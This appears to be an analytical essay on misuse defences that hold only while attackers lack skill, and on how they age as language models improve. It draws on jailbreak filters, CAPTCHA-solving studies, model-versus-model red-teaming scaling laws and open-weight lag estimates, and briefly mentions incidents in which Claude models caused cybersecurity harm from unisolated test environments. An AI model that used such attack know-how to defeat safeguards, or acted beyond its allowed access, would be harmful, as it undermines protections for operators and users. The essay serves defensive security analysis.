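# Defences that depend on an attacker's limited ability, and how they age as AI models improve

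## Defences that rely on what an attacker cannot do

Companies that offer language models add defences against misuse. Some of these, called inability-based defences, work only while attackers lack some skill or capacity. Language models can supply skills that attackers lack, and they have improved quickly, so these defences may weaken as the models get better.

Suppose a company places a filter in front of its model to block requests for dangerous help, but the filter can process only ordinary English. Anyone can get a request past it by writing in a simple code, but this achieves nothing while the model cannot process the code either. Once users and the model can converse in a form that the filter cannot process, the protection is gone, even though the filter has not changed. The example is close to practice, since *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) includes requests in cipher,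 and requests in languages with little training data, among the known families of attack on language models.

### Attacker, target and defence

An attacker is anyone who tries to defeat a defence, and the target is the model or system the defence protects. The defence can be almost anything that stands between the two, such as a filter, training that makes a model refuse, a person who watches what a model does, or a missing network connection.

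The attacker may be a person working alone, a person helped by a model, or a model acting on its own, and each has different limits. A person alone needs training, time and money. A person with a model can draw on the model's training and save much of the time, but depends on how able the model is and whether it will help. A model acting on its own is limited by its ability and by the tools and connections its operators allow it. There are already real cases of this last kind. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and said it believed none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

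These defences can fail when the target improves, even if the attacker does not. In the filter example, the protection ended because the target had learned to read the code.

### Barrier, friction and missing skill

Defences hold for different reasons. A hard barrier stops even a more skilful attacker within any feasible budget, given its stated assumptions. A long encryption key is the standard example. Friction makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, but not impossible. For example, requiring a new phone number for every account creates friction for anyone who needs thousands of accounts. Other defences rely on a missing skill, so that an attacker does not know how to carry out the attack, however much time is available. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, relied on a skill that programs lacked. Similarly, many software flaws have done no harm because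 few people could turn them into a working break-in.

Friction and missing skill overlap, because an attacker who cannot find a flaw in a program can pay somebody who can. The obstacle then becomes money. Both count as inability-based, because in each case the attacker lacks know-how, time or money. A hard barrier does not, because no realistic amount of these would get an attacker past it.

A team that attacks a system for a week and fails will report the same result whether it met a barrier, ran out of time or lacked an idea. How long that result stays true depends on why the team failed, which is difficult to tell from outside.

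Security engineers have tried to measure friction with the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder discussed the idea alongside their 1975 design principles, but according to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, they thought it applied only "imperfectly" to computer systems. Because the work factor depends partly on the attacker, it goes out of date when attackers change, even if the mechanism stays the same.

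### Kerckhoffs's principle and the encryption key

Cryptographers ran into the problem of missing skill long before computers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, complained that French scholars and teachers were recommending ciphers for war that any codebreaker with a little experience would open in under an hour. He blamed neglect. France had closed the offices that used to open private letters, the post had become safe, and no serious work on codebreaking was in print, so few people had any idea what a codebreaker could do. He tells of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to attempt it without the key, and the officer had the text within a few hours. (Luckily for the secret, he was the minister's son.)

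Kerckhoffs also thought friction was too weak a defence. Some authorities of his day argued that a cipher only needed to hold for three or four hours, because orders in the field stop mattering after that. He answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, such as a report from a besieged commander to the army coming to relieve him. He added that once the enemy has broken a key, they can immediately read every later message that uses it. The problem is worse in software, because one attacker can turn a week of work into a tool that other people run in a minute.

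His remedy was a list of six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which became famous, was that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. He meant secrecy of the tables, code books and devices, which too many people have to handle, and not of the key. In the modern version, which Petitcolas (2023) gives in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security depends only on the choice of keys, and designers treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also draws a more general rule from the list: every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

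A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which concerns what attackers know, and still depend on what they cannot do. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source program, for example, but its safety may still depend on how few readers have the skill to spot the flaw in it.

Encryption avoids this dependence by making its assumption about the attacker explicit. A cipher has information-theoretic security if an attacker with unlimited time and computing power still cannot recover the message. Shannon proved that the one-time pad has this property, but it needs a new random key, as long as the message, each time. Most encryption in use has only computational security, which means that unlimited computing power would break it but no attacker has nearly enough. Kerckhoffs had earlier set a similar requirement, that a cipher be "materially", if not mathematically, indecipherable.

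A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values. An attacker who tests *N* different keys a second for *T* seconds finds the right one with probability *N* × *T* / 2^*k*, which reaches 1 when every key has been tested. The formula has no term for skill, because the attacker already knows the cipher and only has to try keys.

Suppose an attacker can test a trillion keys a second and also employs a specialist, at $100 an hour, who needs 40 hours to find a way round a content filter. A new model then makes both tasks 1,000 times faster at the same hourly price.

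| Work (invented figures) | Before | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Searching all 128-bit keys | 2^128 trials, about 10^19 years | the effort of about 2^118 trials, about 10^16 years |
| Searching all 56-bit keys | about 20 hours | about 72 seconds |
| The specialist's job | 40 hours, $4,000 | under 2.5 minutes, $4 |

A 1,000-fold speed-up shortens a 128-bit key search by only about ten bits, because 1,000 is close to 2^10. The search would still take several hundred thousand times the age of the universe, and the defender can cancel the attacker's gain by making the key ten bits longer, which honest users would barely notice. To offset the same speed-up, the owner of the content filter would need a filter that is 1,000 times harder to get round, and nobody knows how to build one.

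This is why a long encryption key is not an inability-based defence in the sense meant here, although it too assumes a bounded attacker. Its designers assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and every known technique, and lacks only the computation needed to find the key. They choose how much computation that takes and can state the amount. Language models provide cheaper and more skilful labour, but this does not come near to making up for the missing computation. The protection depends on the length of the key, as the middle row of the table shows, and a short key only adds friction. The Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher of the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, and by the end of the 1990s codebreakers were finding them by brute-force search.

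Almost no useful cipher comes with a proof that there is no shortcut to breaking it. Cryptographers instead assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and a brilliant enough attacker, human or machine, might overturn that assumption. The definition of a hard barrier allows for this with the words "given its stated assumptions". Attackers can also steal the key or exploit a mistake in the program that uses it. But the assumption is public and precise, and specialists have spent decades trying to refute it, so it is far better specified and tested than the assumptions behind a typical filter.

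Defences for language models seldom permit a statement of this sort. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compare them with older work on image classifiers, where researchers could limit the attacker in advance, for instance to a change of at most 8/255 in each pixel. Nobody has found a similar limit for text. Any input might draw out a harmful answer, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues conclude that no existing approach produces a system whose security anyone can formally analyse or quantify. They also observed, in early 2025, that people still beat automated methods at finding the worst inputs. If so, part of the protection at that time came from a shortage of people who could do this.

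### What "degrade" can mean

People who say that a defence degrades may mean that the attack success rate rises, that each success takes the attacker fewer resources, or that more people can attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks, or of harmful requests tried, that succeed under stated rules.

The cost per success equals the cost per attempt divided by the attack success rate. If half of the invented specialist's attempts succeed both before and after the speed-up, a test that reports only success rates would show no change, even though the cost per success has dropped from $8,000 to $8.

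The number of able attackers can change independently of both, and an increase can even lower the success rate. Suppose 100 specialists make one attempt each and 50 succeed. A model then lets 10,000 beginners make one attempt each as well, and one in twenty succeeds. The defender now faces 550 successful attacks instead of 50, while the overall success rate has fallen from 50% to about 5%. These figures are also invented, but the pattern only requires newcomers who succeed less often than the existing attackers.

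A claim that a defence "still works" needs a measure, such as the success rate of attacks, their cost, or the number of people who could mount them. Published tests of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its safety training should make it refuse, mostly report success rates, because researchers can measure those with a fixed list of requests and a few models. The other two are harder to measure, and both change directly when AI models supply skill at low cost. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to write software exploits as a "step-change" over earlier models. The worry about this is partly who can now attack, and at what price. A 128-bit key is unusual in that a 1,000-fold speed-up leaves all three measures practically unchanged.

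### The attacker that a defender assumes

Every security claim explicitly or implicitly assumes a particular kind of attacker, and the choice of attacker can decide the result. Reš and colleagues state their choice explicitly, which makes their prompt filter, AlcaTRAz, a useful example. It adds punctuation marks at certain positions in each prompt before the model receives it. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or layout, so a few stray brackets can spoil them, while an ordinary question stays readable. An evolutionary search chose the positions and the marks.

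Reš and colleagues tested the filter on 33 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 22 kinds of jailbreak. Another model scored each answer to a harmful request from 0, for a refusal, to 10, for full compliance. With the filter, the share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and the mean score fell from 6.65 to 4.48. The filter worked especially well on cipher requests, cutting their median score from 9 to 2. On harmless questions, where a high score means a good answer, the mean fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The researchers had used the same scoring model to guide their search for the rewriting rule, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect how that model scores answers.

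All of these results concern an attacker who does not know that the filter exists. The researchers also describe an attacker who knows that some defence of this kind is running, a situation they call realistic but did not test, and one who knows the exact rewriting rule and can redesign the attack around it. They claim no robustness against this last attacker. Their caution is reasonable, because they cite work in which adaptive attackers mostly succeeded more than 95% of the time against two earlier defences, one of which also alters prompts at random. The attack that best survived their own filter, with a median score still at 8, searches automatically for a string of text that works, and an attacker can run that search again with the filter in place. The researchers add that papers on prompt-level defences commonly leave out attackers who tailor their attack to the defence.

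The rewriting rule falls short of Kerckhoffs's standard, which says that a system's security should depend only on the secrecy of a key that is easy to change. The same rule is used for all 33 models, so an attacker who learns it for one model knows it for all of them. It is also slow to replace, since the published settings of 50 candidate rules, 230 training prompts and 105 rounds of search imply roughly 1.2 million calls to the target model for each new rule. A computer can generate a new encryption key in a moment.

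The three attackers differ in what they know, but each also needs some ability. An attacker who has never heard of the filter might infer it by sending many variants of a prompt and comparing the answers, and one who knows the rule must still devise an attack that works despite it. Both tasks take patience and some expertise, and a capable model could supply much of each. The measured figures therefore depend on the assumption that attackers lack information and, less obviously, the means or persistence to get it.

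## The argument that these defences expire, and the case of CAPTCHAs

The case for expecting inability-based defences to fail has four premises. X stands for whatever the attacker cannot yet do.

1. The defence works because attackers cannot do X.
2. X is the kind of task that models get better at as their general capability rises.
3. Attackers will get models that can do X.
4. The defence will not improve as fast as the attackers do.

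If all four premises hold, the protection ends, but the argument doesn't establish when. It covers only the protection that came from the attacker's inability, so "because" in premise 1 has to mean "only because".

### Where the argument can fail

A company may credit its content filter for a year without a successful attack when attacks actually failed because the company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests. In that case, attackers who learn to get past the filter will still fail, and premise 1 is false. A tester can check this by giving a test attacker the ability to get past the filter, leaving everything else in place, and seeing whether the attack succeeds. Until this is tested, years without a successful attack are weak evidence about the filter.

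Premise 2 is doubtful for some skills. General capability is the broad ability that rises across many unrelated tests when developers train a better model, and a particular skill need not rise with it. Controllability, meaning how well a model can shape its own chain of thought when asked to, may be one such skill. But targeted training may still produce a skill that general progress does not. The argument therefore holds in a weaker form, in which X arrives either with general progress or through training that an attacker can afford.

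One objection to premise 4 is that defenders can use better models too. They can search for their own weak points, train stronger filters and replace broken ones sooner. But they are at a disadvantage because they must cover every gap and avoid annoying honest users, while an attacker needs only one gap. Which side gains more from the same model has to be measured, and the answer may differ between defences.

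### What restricted access buys

The objection to premise 3 is that attackers may not get the models. Developers of the most capable models mostly keep the model files on their own computers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw a model. They lose these options with an open-weight model, because users can remove its safety training and run copies that nobody monitors. How long attackers must wait for a capable model depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones.

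In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 index points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

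The figures for hacking are similar. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading Chinese models in mid-2026. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the network results less weight because it had far fewer networks than short tasks. It puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025.

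It is unclear whether the lag is heading towards zero. The Decoder reported that a joint British and American test found that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, was ahead of GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at 6 to 7 months. All such figures are approximate. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, points out that these comparisons test models in simple standard set-ups rather than in the coding tools that developers train them to use.

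Restricted access therefore gives defenders perhaps four to seven months from the day a closed model first acquires the skill, which AISI describes as preparation time. A security team can fix a known flaw in that time, but the owner of a system built into millions of devices probably cannot replace it. Access cannot be restricted again afterwards, because nobody can recall files that people have already downloaded. The skill may also become cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for V4-Pro.

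Defenders may not get even these months. If older open models can already do X, it doesn't matter how far they trail the best closed ones. Paying customers can also use closed models from the day of release, so keeping a model closed helps only if its developer notices and stops misuse. Both problems arose with CAPTCHAs.

### A test built on unsolved problems

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot asked its readers to vote for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs that voted for their own schools. Each school finished with about 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000. Programs were also signing up for thousands of free email accounts a minute.

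A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", was meant to stop this. In 2003, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues formally defined it in *CAPTCHA* using three numbers, α, β and η. At least a share α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, and it must be possible to turn any program that passes with a probability above η into a solution to a hard AI problem. "Hard" means that no current program solves the problem and that AI researchers agree a solution is hard to find. Premise 1 is therefore part of the definition, since the test protects a website only while a particular problem stays unsolved.

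Von Ahn and colleagues took this approach from cryptography. They wanted designers to state the assumption precisely and publish the test's code, hiding only the random choice of puzzle from the attacker, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle. They admitted that nobody could prove such a test secure, because the human brain is a kind of program that passes it. They called the outcome "win-win" because either the test keeps programs out or somebody has solved a useful AI problem. They said many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually.

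"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" recommended building tests on useful problems, so that breaking a test would at least bring progress in AI. This made premise 2 very likely to come true. Thousands of researchers with no interest in attacking websites wanted computers to read messy text and recognise objects in photographs, and their work also gave attackers the ability they had lacked.

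A longer key makes encryption harder to break, but CAPTCHAs have no equivalent setting, as von Ahn and colleagues noted. They proposed repeating the test instead. If the best program solves a puzzle 10% of the time, a website that demands two correct answers in a row cuts the program's chance of passing to 1%. The number of puzzles needed to tell people from programs grows roughly with 1/(β − η)², where β is people's success rate and η is the best program's, so it rises steeply as programs catch up with people.

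Suppose people solve 90% of puzzles, and a website wants to admit at least 95% of people and at most 5% of programs. If a program solves 10% of puzzles, the website can meet both targets by setting three puzzles and requiring two correct answers. If the program solves 70%, the website needs about 40 puzzles, and few visitors would put up with that. No number of puzzles can meet both targets once programs solve them as often as people do.

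Expiry does less harm to a CAPTCHA than to a cipher, because a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the minute in which somebody answers it, while an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years. If a new program solves the puzzle, the owner can switch to a different one, and everything the old puzzle already protected stays protected. Switching in this way depends on the owner noticing the problem and having a better puzzle ready.

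### Solving rates from 2016 to 2026

The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted words. As programs learned to read them, websites moved to pictures. In 2014 Google introduced reCAPTCHA v2, which asks some visitors to click on every picture that contains, for example, a bus or a fire hydrant. According to *Dazed & Confused* (2023), researchers had shown four years before that introduction that such image tasks were insecure.

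By 2023, programs were better than people at the common types of CAPTCHA. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) measured human accuracy of 50–85%, and programs scored well above that range. Programs were also clearly faster on every type except Google's image puzzle, which took them 17.5 seconds and people 18. People took 22 seconds when the puzzle interrupted an ordinary task. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) then used a program to solve all of Google's image puzzles. They found no significant difference in how many puzzles people and programs had to solve before Google let them through.

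Four groups tested newer models in 2026. Liu, Luo and colleagues designed 27 new types of puzzle to stop AI agents that operate a web browser (*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*). Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten types, including distorted text, sliders and jigsaws (*HLL*). Zhang, Fan and colleagues built 20 types and trained a small model to solve them (*CaptchaArena*). Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested Google's live CAPTCHA service in 500 sessions, some of them on real login pages (*Robot Visions*).

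| Date | Puzzles | Best machine result | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google's image puzzles | 70.8% | Sivakorn and others, as cited by Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
| 2024 | Google's image puzzles | 100% | Plesner and colleagues |
| 2025 | 26 types | 60.7% | Teoh and others, as cited by Sivakorn and Gottlieb |
| February 2026 | 27 new types | 5.9% (people 98.8%) | Liu and colleagues |
| June 2026 | 10 types | 90.0% | Song and colleagues |
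| September 2026 | 20 types | 71.7% (people 94.1%) | Zhang and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Google's live service, per session | 92.6% | Sivakorn and Gottlieb |

The puzzles differ too much for the rates to form a single trend. Liu and colleagues also found that leading models solved 80–100% of puzzles of older types. For their own set, they kept a new type only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved under 30% of a trial batch and people solved over 90%, so the 5.9% partly reflects how they chose the puzzles. The result supports the objection to premise 4, because it shows that people could still design puzzles that the models of early 2026 failed, but it does not show how long such puzzles last.

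Letting a model reason for longer helped little. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.6% at its lowest setting and 3.2% at its highest. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that training aimed at the puzzles may matter more. They started from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that solved 11.4% of their puzzles. It failed mostly because it never pressed the submit button. It scored 56.6% on the four types that submit automatically and almost nothing on the other sixteen. A model about four times its size from the same family also scored 11.4%, but the small model's failure to submit makes this weaker evidence against premise 2 than it appears.

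The researchers then trained the small model on 12,000 example puzzles and let it practise on others. It reached 71.7%, slightly above the best of three closed models, at 69.2%. The gain came from modest training rather than a larger model, so an attacker would not have had to wait for general progress in AI. However, the training carried over poorly to unfamiliar puzzles, and the model solved only 20% of an outside collection based on puzzles from real websites. A new type of puzzle can still delay attackers, at least until they collect enough examples. An attacker who obtained one of the generators that Liu and colleagues built would have ideal training material, because the generators can produce almost unlimited puzzles with known answers.

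The human rates also call for caution, because Zhang and colleagues' 94.1% comes from two annotators and Liu and colleagues describe their human study as small. Ordinary visitors may do worse, as the 2023 rates of 50–85% suggest, and a website cannot make its puzzles harder than those visitors will tolerate.

The live test is the closest to what a real attacker would face. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on an ordinary laptop, which got only 58% of one kind of puzzle and 43.5% of the other entirely right. Yet 92.6% of sessions ended in a pass, after a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds. Google seems to accept some imperfect answers, and it offers another puzzle after a wrong one. If one success in five independent tries is enough, a program that solves 43.5% of puzzles gets through with probability 1 − (1 − 0.435)⁵, or about 94%. Von Ahn and colleagues had wanted to keep programs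 out by requiring several correct answers. Allowing several tries instead helps programs get through, but honest visitors need the extra chances because they make mistakes too.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb also gave the puzzles to a commercial assistant, Claude, with instructions in plain English. It solved 95.5% of the first kind, at an average of 15 cents each, and 50.5% of the second, at an average of 27 cents, but it was often too slow for the live service's time limit. Neither of the usual limits on access was much of an obstacle here, since old free models were good enough and a paid one did the work on request.

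### What replaced the puzzles

Many visitors now never see a puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores a visitor's behaviour from 0, for a suspected program, to 1, for a likely human. The site owner decides which scores are good enough, and a doubtful visitor may still get a picture puzzle. The older v2 also considers a visitor's history, and Plesner and colleagues found evidence that cookies and browser history strongly influence its decisions. So for some years, checks on visitors' history provided part of the protection that people credited to the puzzles.

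Sivakorn and Gottlieb tried to separate the effect of the puzzles from that of Google's risk system by starting every session in a fresh browser with no account or history. They blame their 37 failed sessions on the risk system, which kept serving puzzles until the program reached its limit of 20. The type of puzzle probably mattered too, since sessions with only the easier kind succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 86–88% when at least half the puzzles were the harder kind.

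Behaviour scoring depends largely on a program's inability to browse, move a mouse and build up a history as a person does. It still gives some protection, since Song and colleagues report that success rates fell further when a correct answer had to come with a plausible record of actions. But models can learn to imitate human behaviour, and an attacker can buy old accounts or create new ones and wait, so requiring a long history only adds friction. Scoring also reduces privacy. *Dazed & Confused* concludes that Google runs reCAPTCHA v2 to collect tracking data and free image labels, although weak puzzles alone cannot prove a motive.

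Device checks have a firmer basis. A chip in the visitor's phone or computer signs a message with a secret key, which shows that the request comes from a genuine device. To forge the signature, an attacker would have to break the cryptography or extract the key, so this part is a hard barrier under the usual assumptions. But the signature does not show who is operating the device. An attacker can buy a thousand phones and let programs run them, so the protection depends on the price of phones.

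Some defenders hope that each attempt will cost too much. Liu and colleagues argue that their puzzles make attacks "financially ruinous", and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did cost about $3,122 to run while solving 5.9% of them. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% for a total of $6.50. If that total covers the main set of 519 puzzles, each success cost about 40 cents. That might deter someone who wants a million email accounts to send spam, but not someone who wants concert tickets to resell. Time was a better obstacle, since the models that reasoned longest took 16 to 77 minutes per puzzle, while people took about 31 seconds. Both the cost and the delay are likely to shrink as models get cheaper and faster. A fee or deposit charged by the website would not, but honest visitors would have to pay it too.

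### How far the case carries over

All four premises came true for Google's image puzzles. The case shows that a defence can expire as the argument predicts, and that it can stay in use long after it has stopped working. Work cited by Sivakorn and Gottlieb found CAPTCHAs on over a quarter of the top million websites, and 94% of those sites used visual puzzles.

One case cannot show how often these defences expire or how quickly. CAPTCHAs are a natural example because they are known to have failed, but a fair estimate would also have to count defences that people expected models to break and that held. CAPTCHAs were also unusually exposed, because their designers chose problems that AI researchers already wanted to solve, and because an attacker learns at once whether an answer was right and can easily try again.

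Premise 4 is the hardest to apply to defences other than CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA must be easy enough for an ordinary person to solve, and people do not improve from one year to the next. A content filter has no such limit, because its owner can replace it with a more capable model.

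## When attacker and target both improve

Replacing a model with a more capable one helps only if the new model is harder to attack, and attackers upgrade too. Premise 4 therefore depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the attacker's absolute ability or by the attacker's lead over the target. If absolute ability determines it, an attacker who reaches a certain level succeeds against any target, and defenders gain nothing by upgrading. If the lead determines it, defenders can hold the success rate steady by improving their models as fast as attackers improve, but the rate rises if they don't upgrade.

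Much of the evidence concerns training models to refuse harmful requests. This defence is part of the target model, so a company that replaces the model also replaces the defence.

### Models that try to persuade other models

Panfilov and colleagues, in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), tested this by having models attack each other. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They paired 22 attacking models with 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. In each pair, the attacker tried to talk the target into answering 50 harmful requests, as a persuasive person might, with up to 25 tries at each request. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one try worked.

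The researchers first removed the attackers' safety training so that a capable model would not score badly just because it refused to take part. This step is realistic, since real attackers can do the same with any open-weight model.

To compare the abilities of attackers and targets, the researchers used their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. Models with higher scores were better at both attacking and resisting attacks, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more able than the attacker. Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social science questions, which makes some sense if the skill involved is persuasion.

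### The capability gap as a formula

The researchers summarised these results with a formula based on the logit, which rescales percentages. The logit of a share *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, *p* / (1 − *p*). A score of 0.50 has a logit of 0, while 0.80 has 1.39, 0.90 has 2.20 and 0.95 has 2.94. The rescaling gives more weight to progress near the top of a test, where each point is harder to gain. Moving from 0.90 to 0.95 halves a model's errors and adds 0.75 to its logit, whereas moving from 0.50 to 0.60 adds only 0.41.

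The capability gap is the attacker's ability minus the target's, measured on the same test. Here it is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's. The formula is then a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* sets how quickly success rises with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally able. Panfilov and colleagues give *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With that slope, each one-unit increase in the gap multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6.

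The minus sign in front of 0.79 is doubtful. It implies that an attacker succeeds against an equally able target on 31% of requests, yet the paper calls such an attacker "highly effective". The paper's appendix uses the same formula and lists a positive *b* for most of the targets that follow the trend. With *b* = +0.79, the figure would be 69%, which fits the description better. The table therefore gives percentages for both signs, calculated from the formula rather than measured.

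| Attacker's score | Target's score | Success if *b* = −0.79 | Success if *b* = +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.898 | 0.80 | 64% | 90% |
| 0.898 | 0.90 | 30% | 68% |
| 0.898 | 0.95 | 11% | 37% |
| 0.62 | 0.80 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 65% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 87% | 97% |

Both columns change in the same direction, though a defender would care a great deal which one is right. Raising the target's score from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 15, whatever the value of *b*.

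The formula uses only the gap in ability between attacker and target, so equal progress on both sides leaves the predicted success unchanged. An attacker at 0.62 facing a target at 0.80 has the same predicted success as an attacker at 0.80 facing a target at about 0.907. This partly supports the view that relative ability decides whether an attack succeeds. However, the appendix reports different values of *b* for different targets, and these would be the same if only the gap mattered. Something besides the test score therefore affects how well a model resists.

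### Human testers and ageing systems

The first three rows of the table keep the attacker at 0.898, the score that Panfilov and colleagues use to represent a human. As targets improve, the human's predicted success rate falls from 64% to 30% and then to 11%, using the printed value of *b*. Companies that rely on human testers should therefore expect them to find less and less. When the testers stop succeeding, people of similar skill would probably fail too, but this is little evidence of how an attacker with a strong model would do.

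Even at the lowest of these rates, the attacker faces only friction. If all tries were independent and equally likely to work, success on 64% of requests within 25 tries would mean that about one try in 25 works, and success on 11% would mean about one in 200. Real tries are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and some requests are easier than others, but the comparison roughly shows the added effort. Two hundred tries would exhaust most people, but a program could make them quickly unless somebody limited its access.

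The last four rows keep the target at 0.80 and let the attackers improve. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on such a model and tests it when the best attackers available score 0.62. The formula predicts that attacks will succeed on 9% of requests. Once attackers score 0.95, it predicts 87%, even though the bank has changed nothing. The 9% in the launch test report would still be correct for the attackers available at that time.

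The slope also suggests how soon such a report goes out of date. An attacker's odds of success double when its logit rises by 0.40, for example when its score goes from 0.80 to just under 0.86. A single new generation of models could improve scores that much. The owner of an ageing system can repeat the test with current attackers and replace the model when the result becomes unacceptable.

An owner who upgrades regularly is in a better position. Many attackers will use open models, which trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If that delay continues to mean about the same gap in ability, these attackers' success rate against a company that always runs the newest closed model would stay roughly constant as AI improves, though it could be high.

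The newest closed model may also refuse to help an attacker, so refusal training in one company's model can protect other companies' models too, as long as the model keeps refusing. The experiment left this out by removing the attacker models' safety training.

### What a test score leaves out

Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models from Meta, did not follow the trend. A test score is therefore not enough to predict how well a particular model will resist attack, and its owner would have to test its resistance directly to find out.

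Safety training may also explain part of the trend, because developers put more work into it over the same years in which their models became more capable. If so, a very capable target with careless safety training would resist attacks less well than the formula predicts. This objection applies less to the attacker models, because the researchers had removed those models' safety training.

MMLU-Pro stands in for both persuasion and resistance to persuasion, though it measures neither, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A developer could train a model specifically to attack, much as modest training on example puzzles turned a weak model into a good CAPTCHA solver. The model's success rate might then rise while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed.

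Representing a human by a single score is a bigger simplification. People who attack models professionally have practised a skill that no knowledge test covers. People also work in teams, share what they find and use models themselves. A score of 0.898 no longer describes someone who has a new model draft and revise every message. The predicted fall to 11% applies to an unaided person whose methods never improve.

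Forecasts for stronger models also extend the line beyond the data. Near the top of a test, small differences in score become large differences in logit. If the target scores 0.97 instead of 0.95, the predicted success rate of an attacker scoring 0.898 drops from 11% to under 5%. A few badly written questions could cause that two-point difference, so predictions in this range are fragile. A test on which most new models score close to 1 would be little use for measuring the gap between attacker and target.

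### When both sides buy more computing power

Other attacks use a program instead of persuasion, searching for a string of text that changes a model's answer when added to the input. These attacks require computing power more than skill with words. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both use more computing power in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*.

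The researchers used two families of open models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, the numbers set in training, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam or whether a film review is positive. Even the smallest model did well on many of these when not attacked, getting at least 98% of the spam examples right. The researchers counted only examples that a model classified correctly before the attack, to avoid mistaking a weak model's ordinary errors for successful attacks. Another task tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

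Size alone was an unreliable defence. On film reviews, one of the search attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no difference. Larger models were consistently better at resisting attacks on the harmful requests, and Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat versions had received safety training. That fits the suspicion that the trend in the capability-gap study depends partly on safety training.

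The researchers then added adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model, trains it on the attacked examples with the correct answers, and repeats the process. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but more computing power overall, because they use more computation on each example.

Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so the slope shows how fast the attacker's compute must grow relative to the defender's. At a slope of 1, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs too. At a hypothetical slope of one half, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much, and a defender who used 100 times more compute would raise the attacker's requirement only tenfold.

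The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attack success rate rises if both sides double their spending. Lengthening an encryption key favours the defender far more.

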